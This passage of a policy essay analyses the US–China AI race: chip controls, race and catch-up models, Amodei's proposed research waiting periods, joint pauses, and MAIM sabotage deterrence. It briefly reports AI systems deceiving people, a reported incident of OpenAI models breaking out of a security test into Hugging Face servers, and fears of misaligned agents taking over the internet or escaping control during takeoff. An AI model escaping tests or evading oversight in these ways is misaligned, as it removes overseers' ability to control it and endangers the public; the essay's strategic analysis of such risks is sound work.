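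The study is weaker evidence than it sounds. Higher research spending at Chinese firms would support Abiri's argument, but if the affected firms were mostly foreign suppliers that lost Chinese customers, the same finding would mean that the controls had done little damage to the leader's industry. Patents also don't show whether a company can produce millions of good chips.

China's record in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, is another reason to doubt that it will become independent quickly. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and China has been unable to buy them since 2019. The Shanghai company SMEE has been trying to build lithography machines for more than 20 years, but by 2025 it had almost no market share and hadn't produced even the most advanced type of the previous generation.

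SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets around the ban by using older ASML machines to print each layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. Grunewald thought this method would probably reach a hard limit around the 2 and 1.4 nanometre chip generations. TSMC was starting to mass-produce 2 nanometre chips in 2025. Grunewald also expected China to lack extreme ultraviolet machines for at least another five years. Manheim pointed to Chinese work on alternative light sources and printing methods, any of which could shorten that time.

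China was also trying to make its own chips long before Washington restricted AI chips in 2022, so the controls can't be responsible for the whole effort. The two main controls probably have opposite effects on it. Banning finished chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, while banning chipmaking equipment makes it harder for them to meet that demand. A policy that blocked Nvidia's chips but allowed equipment sales would do the most to help China become independent.

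Through the early 2030s, the shortage of equipment probably matters more than the extra demand, so controls widen the American lead. The balance could reverse later. Suppose China would reach independence in chipmaking in 2045 without controls and in 2040 with them. If takeoff came in 2032, China would have fewer chips because of the controls, but if it came in 2042, they would have left China with a chip industry that Washington could no longer cut off.

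A government that expected the later date might prefer to keep selling chips and save an embargo as a threat. But that threat is of little use in a fast takeoff, because an embargo doesn't remove the chips a rival has already installed.

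## Spending a lead on safety

A leader can also use part of its lead to make its AI safer, as in Amodei's example of spending six months of a two-year lead. This works only if American labs would slow down and China would then take long enough to catch up.

### Why close races are dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

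A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can therefore be only as careful as the level at which these two payoffs are equal:

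s = Δ / e

With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.8 reduces that chance to 20%, and so does halving the enmity. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
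| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because teams take more risks when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can destroy the trust teams need to reach an agreement.

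In this model, what matters is a lab's lead over its closest rival. For an American lab, that rival is usually another American lab, so a large lead over China doesn't by itself let any of them slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect of this competition using a takeoff model based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Three competing labs get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown. The September safety accord wouldn't slow the race in this model, because it lets each lab decide how much compute to put into research.

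A lead could also make the follower more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round a player could take a safe step of 1 or an unsafe step of 1.5, which paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also chose the unsafe step more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. The association was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers looked for it after the data did not support their original hypotheses.

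### What ordinary safety rules cost

Cutting corners on safety is tempting only if it makes a lab much faster, and skipping the measures in recent American bills would save very little. The bills mostly require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

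A 2% increase would reduce a 10-to-1 compute advantage to about 9.8 to 1. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that shortens the lead by about three days.

Chip policy matters far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. If those ratios lasted, they would give the United States leads of about 18, 12 and 4 months.

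Safety rules might even lengthen the lead. California's law makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and chip tracking used to verify an agreement would also make smuggling harder. But Alexander's three-day estimate applies only to rules about disclosure and testing. A rule that stopped labs from using their newest models for research would shorten the lead by much more.

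### An extra year or two

Amodei now wants rules of that kind. In his September essay, he wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. That is why he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk so much.

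Under his plan, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access to AI companies that employees have, which Anthropic has already promised. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where coordination is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls and, as Stan reports, crack down on smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centres, to preserve its lead while American labs spent some of it on safety.

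In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A lab that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

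The AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which supports most of the proposals but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He wants American labs to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

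Lifland also reports how much Amodei's measures would delay AI in the group's takeoff model. The last column compares the longer delay with a six-month lead.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 58% to 83% |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 15% |
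| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | – | 1% to 2% |

These are medians of wide distributions. The first row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays grow during takeoff because each model is built with help from an older, weaker one, which delays it and delays its successor even more. Delaying a pretraining run, the first and longest stage of training, matters much less because the lab's other research continues.

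Anthropic has adopted the two smaller measures, and the United States could adopt them without losing much of its lead. The 60-to-90-day wait would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead. It would use up most of a 93-day lead, which is how far *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro to trail the best closed models. The wait would still provide at most a quarter of the year that Amodei hoped for in September. To provide two years, an agency would have to make the wait at least eight times as long, and a lead of four to eight months couldn't cover that.

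Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how quickly safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan shows why this matters with a scenario in which the final model of the takeoff would be 57 times as dangerous as a regulator allows unless safety research reduced the danger. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times, which would take at least 17 months if a lab used all its compute for it. The lab has 30 months, because a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and a rival would need about 12 more to catch up.

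If safety research were half as productive, the work would take 34 months, and no schedule could keep the danger below the limit without letting the rival catch up. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose the value to match the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation with a year's delay could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The calculation can't show whether Amodei is right, but it shows that if this value is off by a factor of two, a year's delay could be useless for keeping that promise.

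### How long China would need

The calculation uses 12 months, which is longer than today's lead, because Chinese labs would slow down too if American labs did. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want forecasters to estimate what the gap would be during a slowdown. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spies, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models. They would deal with distillation first because it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

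Suppose a follower is 100 points behind, and both sides gain 16.7 points a month, so the lag is six months. The follower gets 3.3 of those points from its own research and 13.3 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. It gains only 10 points a month when it has closed half the gap, and fewer than five near the end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the catch-up time as

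T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Here δ is 0.133 and u is 4, so the follower needs 12 months. If it had been keeping pace entirely through its own research, it would need only six.

The 12-month figure is a guess by the AI Futures Project. Gan inferred from it that a follower six months behind gets about 81% of its progress from the leader. The same guess implies 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Citing these percentages as evidence that China needs a year would be circular.

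China may also catch up sooner. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The Chinese lab would then work at 53% of the American lab's speed, compared with 13% in Gan's main scenario. When Gan tries speeds of 42% and 71%, the follower catches up in 7.6 and 6.0 months, respectively. A planner should probably count on six to twelve months, though twelve would require China to depend heavily on American discoveries.

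Washington could lengthen that time by making copying harder or by limiting China's compute. In Gan's main scenario, these policies change how long the leader can pause before the follower overtakes it:

| Policy | Longest pause | Chance of catastrophe after that pause |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.4 months | 24% |
| Cut the speed of the follower's own research by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
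| Halve the rate of copying | 15.2 months | 18% |

Research speed in this model rises with the square root of compute, so cutting the follower's speed by 25% means taking away about 44% of its research chips. That adds only a month and a half to the pause, while halving the rate of copying adds more than three months. The table doesn't show which policy is easier, but it suggests that a country that plans to spend its lead on safety should guard its models and methods at least as carefully as its chips. Guarding chips becomes relatively more important if Chinese labs rely more on their own research.

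All the risk figures in the table assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes its takeoff, for example because the leader uses its finished AI to prevent disasters in other countries. Without that assumption, pausing helps much less. A 24-month joint pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger, but the chance is 79% if the follower also completes its own takeoff. A leader that spends its lead on safety may therefore still need a great deal of power over its rival when it finishes.

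### Slowing down without stopping

A leader with much more compute can work on safety without stopping its research. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because it would keep its most valuable advantage, a compute ratio of about 9 to 1 over China, even if its models lost their lead. A lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI workers.

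Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A slower pace would also allow time to protect American labs from spies.

Gan's model supports part of this. In the model, the follower can't overtake a leader that progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In the main scenario, the leader could cut research from 50% of its compute to just under 1% and stay in front. With Parrack's estimate of relative speed, it would need to keep about 14% on research. Either cut would free more than a third of the leader's compute. But at these minimum speeds the gap would gradually shrink to almost nothing, so one stolen model could put China ahead.

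China could also combine its chips in a single project. If four American labs split US compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as all of China. Under the same square-root rule, each would do research 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project. The American labs would still be ahead, but they would have a much smaller lead to use for safety.

Foreign competition also limits what American labs could achieve by coordinating. Under the common rule that stretches takeoff to 69 months, they would devote only 0.06% of their compute to research, and a racing follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months. If the leader chooses a constant research share that minimises global risk while keeping it ahead, it devotes 2.5% of its compute to research and the chance of catastrophe is 57%.

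Slowing down late in takeoff can increase global risk if the follower keeps racing. Gan tests a rule, similar to Amodei's waiting period, that makes labs do research with older models. The rule reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises global risk from 80% to 87% when the follower keeps racing. A monthly limit on danger raises global risk to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, when its AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems. Limiting research to 5% of compute throughout takeoff, with 25% for safety, reduces global risk to 41%.

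These results depend on the assumptions that most of the danger comes late and that the follower never slows down for safety. They are still a reason to prefer limits on research compute to waiting periods. Lifland likes both, but recommends waits longer than 90 days, which could be risky unless China also slowed down.

### Pausing together

If the United States and China both paused, neither would have to spend its lead. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries would make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

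The longer the pause lasted, the less time each country would have to respond if it caught the other cheating. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even while research stops. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it started after a year, it would have more chips and would need 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries' models would stay the same throughout the pause.

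Gan then asks when an agreement is worthwhile. In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1 if it is caught and the race resumes. Cheating stops being better than complying once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. At the start, inspectors could provide that chance if they took an average of 31 months to find a secret project. After two years, they would have to find one in 15 months on average, which requires more than twice as much monitoring.

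In this example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months. At the original cost, it would be 25.5 months if both countries also made a verifiable promise to do equal amounts of safety research. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence, so none of these figures is a forecast, but all fall well short of Plan A's five years.

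If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day of the pause, and the agreement in Gan's example could never start. A compute lead therefore gives the United States more time to respond to Chinese cheating, even if neither country is improving its models. Limiting the supply of new chips in both countries would make that time shrink more slowly. Export controls limit only China's supply, and Beijing may refuse to sign an agreement that leaves them in place.

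## How the threat of sabotage changes a lead's value

A leader that pauses loses some of its lead, but a successful attack could destroy its whole project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any country that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They think it already exists by default, because the great powers can attack one another's AI projects and would have strong reasons to do so.

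### Why a rival would attack

A leader that kept control of a superintelligence might use it to invent weapons its rival can't counter. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of this advantage. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leader could, for example, wreck the rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival's nuclear arsenal would still work. The leader would have a "strategic monopoly" if it could also defeat the arsenal, which would be far harder.

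A leader that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including its rival. A rival government would want to stop the project even if it couldn't tell whether the leader would keep control.

They think the most likely route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research that runs without people. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI each work 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think anyone who tried it at full speed would probably lose control.

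They also cite two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Serious people have therefore contemplated such attacks, but neither attack happened, and both targets went on to build large arsenals.

### From spying to missiles

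A rival can escalate in stages. It can start with espionage against AI companies, then move to covert sabotage that makes training runs fail or turn out badly. It can then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, followed by physical attacks on them, and finally a wider conflict that could involve targets unrelated to AI.

The leader can't easily protect itself. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

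Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff safer. They say each side should tell the other which projects would provoke which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Both should also improve their cyber capabilities so they don't have to use missiles, and put large data centres far from cities. Inspections could help each side tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. AI systems might eventually do the inspections and protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complies.

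They also want an understanding, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, that neither side will fortify its data centres. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

The same reasoning applies to how well a leader should guard its models. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting models against terrorists but not against the most capable states. They think security against those states would make sabotage more likely. It could also take years to achieve, and would require American labs to remove many of their Chinese researchers, who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most of these labs. A leader that follows this advice gives its rival less reason to sabotage it, but has a shorter lead to use for safety work.

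### What a lead is for under MAIM

Chip controls remain important in this scheme, but mainly to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small pariah states, which doesn't require the United States to have ten times as much compute as China. Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to enriched uranium. They want governments to license sales, record every resale, inspect data centres and require chips that can report their location. They hope China will track its own chips as carefully, much as the United States wanted Russia to secure its uranium after the Soviet Union collapsed.

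MAIM's proponents still want the United States to stay competitive. A country's economic power may come to depend on how many AI workers its chips can run, and they list export controls among the ways to secure the supply of chips. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes MAIM as designed partly to "maintain strategic advantage". In their view, then, the United States should use a lead in chips for growth, drones and resilience, and give up only the attempt to turn it into a monopoly on power.

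That lead currently depends on Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts see at least a 10% chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade. An invasion would hurt the West's chip supply more than China's, because China spends as much on its chip industry every year as the entire CHIPS Act, America's chip subsidy programme. If America's stock of chips stopped growing while China's doubled every year, a 10-to-1 lead would disappear in a little over three years. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want the United States to subsidise domestic chip plants, even though the chips would cost more.

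They also say that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which implies a limit to how large a lead can safely be. They don't say what that limit is. Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible" doesn't account for it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the standoff isn't supposed to last for decades. The hope is that growing wealth will improve relations enough for the great powers to supervise a slow intelligence recursion together and share the benefits. A country with more chips would presumably get better terms when negotiating that arrangement, so a compute lead would have some value even to a country that never intends to win a race.

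### When sabotage pays

A simple rule shows what the threat depends on. Sabotage is worthwhile for a rival when

s·p·L > C

Here, s is the chance that sabotage works, p is the chance that the project would otherwise bring disaster for the rival, L is the rival's loss in that disaster, and C is what the rival would lose by attacking, including through retaliation.

The rival's two fears both enter through p. Suppose b is the chance that the project leaves the rival far behind. If that happens, c is the chance that the leader loses control of its AI, and d is the chance that a leader still in control uses it to subjugate the rival. Then

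p = b × (c + (1 − c) × d)

If c is 20% and d is 75%, falling far behind leads to disaster 80% of the time. A rival that expects gradual progress might put b at 5%, which makes p 4%. A rival that expects a fast takeoff might put b at 50% or 75%, which makes p 40% or 60%. In the table, L is 100 and the values for s and C are invented.

| Attack | Chance it works | Cost | Pays if p is above | Net gain at p = 4% | Net gain at p = 40% | Net gain at p = 60% |
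|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.3 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Open cyberattack | 40% | 6 | 15% | −4.4 | 10 | 18 |
| Missile strike | 70% | 35 | 50% | −32.2 | −7 | 7 |

A rival that expects gradual progress does a little covert sabotage, while one that expects a fast takeoff attacks openly. But a fast takeoff also makes the lead look most valuable to the leader. If both sides put b at 5%, the leader has a 4% chance of gaining a decisive advantage with its AI under control, and covert sabotage lowers this by a fifth, to 3.2%. If both put b at 50%, the leader's chance is 40%, and an open cyberattack lowers it by two-fifths, to 24%. These figures don't include the damage from any war that follows.

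Making the AI safer barely reduces the rival's incentive to sabotage. If the leader cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 5%, p would fall only from 40% to 38%, because the rival would still fear an AI that obeys the leader. A believable promise not to subjugate the rival would reduce the incentive much more. If it cut d from 75% to 25%, p would halve.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could back a promise of restraint by requiring its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. But he doubts that a country could bind itself before gaining a decisive advantage, since outside pressure would stop working afterwards. He also thinks the United States may not want to limit itself in this way.

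The table also helps explain the advice against fortifying data centres. At a p of 60%, the rival prefers an open cyberattack to missiles. If the leader improved its computer security until covert sabotage and open cyberattacks each worked only 5% of the time, missiles would become the rival's best option, making an attack that starts a war more likely.

### The trap in racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion without calculations. They grant the assumptions of those who support a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it.

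The United States could avoid that danger in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project that large is very unlikely to stay secret. Or China might expect to win, which requires a race so close that the United States has no time left for safety. A comfortable and visible lead, which most American policy aims for, is therefore the kind most likely to provoke China.

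If Chinese spies can steal American research, the race may help China keep up, but preventing that theft would give China more reason to attack. A large secure project would also concentrate its chips and staff in fewer places, where one attack could do more damage.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful than the MAIM authors about a simple agreement. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should do the same if

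10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above 11%. Inspectors wouldn't have to be very reliable to provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If it were 8 instead of 2, a country would need to be 33% confident that its rival wouldn't race before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, the country would race whatever its rival did. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects the winner to control its superintelligence and be safe from attack, would probably choose a number above 10. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for a low number, but a government that rejects those reasons isn't in a trust dilemma.

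They also expect inspectors to tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI development fairly easily. That looks harder in 2026 than when they wrote, because American labs sell the same models that help design their successors, and the same data centres can run both kinds of work.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Delaney adds that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

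### Whether a rival could see it coming

MAIM works only if each side knows roughly what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither side is likely to know enough. Governments can count chips and data centres fairly well, but better algorithms could matter just as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A country might also attack needlessly because it mistook a rival's purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service as preparation to build superintelligence.

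Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if explosions are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an American project starts pulling far ahead in a given year. Chinese intelligence notices 90% of the real cases but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. An alarm then has only a 32% chance of being real. Since falling far behind leads to disaster 80% of the time in the earlier example, p is 26% after an alarm. That is well above the 15% at which an open cyberattack becomes worthwhile, so China would attack even though the alarm is probably false.

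Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce it. This is a fair defence of inspections, since rivals would spy on and fear one another even without MAIM. But under MAIM both sides would also prepare attacks and leave their data centres exposed, so a false alarm could lead to an attack sooner.

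Other critics object that MAIM has no clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger an attack. Defenders reply that an intelligence recursion is a clear red line, and that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat.

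Vagueness about what is forbidden is more dangerous when the act happens gradually. A country knows whether it has attacked a power grid, but it can automate AI research a little at a time. Delaney points out that the United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs in small steps, so that China never saw a clear moment to intervene. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, couldn't say precisely how much faster the company was improving its models, and foreign spies would have much less access.

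A very fast takeoff could make even a clear threshold useless. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years, leaving plenty of time to respond. The AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff falls within that range.

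But a rival can't use the whole takeoff to respond, because the gap may look normal for most of it. On the accelerating curve used earlier to illustrate an explosion, the gap produced by an eight-month lag is larger than it would be under steady growth only during about the last two months. A rival that watched only the gap and needed three months to confirm the evidence, decide and attack would be too late.

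The rival would have to attack earlier, on evidence that also fits an ordinary American lead, or watch how the leader does its research. It might know exactly what to attack, because the chips would be in known places. But a software-only explosion makes it especially hard to know when to attack, because the leader needn't build anything that a satellite could photograph.

Delaney concludes that MAIM won't work if takeoff is too fast, because China may not notice in time, or too slow, because the United States may never get far enough ahead to frighten China. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to react.

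### Whether an attack would achieve enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country determined to build superintelligence might ignore the threat of sabotage. It would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. In the earlier example, an open cyberattack fails 60% of the time.

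Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A leader that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and may choose less alarming research methods to avoid an attack. If it continues anyway, its rivals learn that it can't be trusted. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't think a country would continue no matter what if it expected steadily harsher attacks. This is plausible if the threatened attacks go beyond the AI project, since they add to what the leader loses by continuing. But a rival would also be most reluctant to carry out those attacks.

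Delaying American progress could still help China a lot. The American lead is probably four to eight months, so an attack that stopped American progress for six months would erase most or all of it if China kept its current pace. But China would slow down if it had less American work to copy. Under the assumptions of Gan's main scenario, a six-month stoppage would shrink a six-month lead to just under two months. The leader could then rebuild its lead if it still had more chips, so China might have to attack repeatedly. A few months' delay could be all that China needs in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one, losing a few months at one project would hardly affect a lead that comes from running ten times as many AI workers.

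RAND's Michael Mazarr makes a broader objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, so both could safely wait. MAIM requires both sides to be able and willing to strike first. He and his colleagues warned that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

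In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They say that MAIM has always been about preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even when the victim can't prove who did it.

Mazarr has the stronger argument. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, while a Chinese attack on American data centres would risk war between two nuclear powers. Secrecy also conflicts with sending a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often behave unpredictably, which would help hide an attack, but a lab that blames a failed run on a software bug doesn't learn that it has crossed a red line. Their case is strongest for cyberattacks that delay a project without anyone having to admit anything, although such sabotage is closer to ordinary spying than to the balance of terror that the name suggests.

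Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch China's progress closely, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and disperse and harden its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller also prefer resilience to an all-out race, and draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

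A rival would have no reason to attack if every kind of attack became unlikely to work. The danger comes during the transition, when a leader has improved its computer security but its buildings are still exposed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through "a thousand incremental steps", which would give both sides years to disperse their chips. In an 18-month takeoff, a government that started hardening its sites after the first alarm would probably still be building when the rival had to decide whether to attack.

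### What Beijing believes

The strategic logic matters only if the rival accepts it. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60%. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are personal judgements, and he acknowledges that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

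Much of the evidence up to early 2026 suggested that Beijing wasn't very worried about losing a race to superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that language models will scale to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest and don't think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching.

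Chinese official publications have since become more worried about AI itself. In January 2026 the People's Daily printed a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher Zeng Yi on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭飞 and 曾毅, 2026). In July, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan responded on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, with *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026). The article says more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, though it also quotes the sceptic Yann LeCun. It blames the incident partly on America's light regulation.

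Qiushi itself went further in November with *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website (求是网) repeated the passage in its own article on 27 November.

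The essay makes it much harder to claim that official China dismisses an intelligence explosion. But the warning is one sentence in a long text mostly about unequal access to AI, slow negotiations and incompatible national rules. Qing Yuan criticises repeated rounds of export controls for splitting the AI supply chain and destroying trust, but doesn't suggest that the country imposing them might soon be able to dominate China. Qing Yuan also doesn't mention sabotage, and recommends starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

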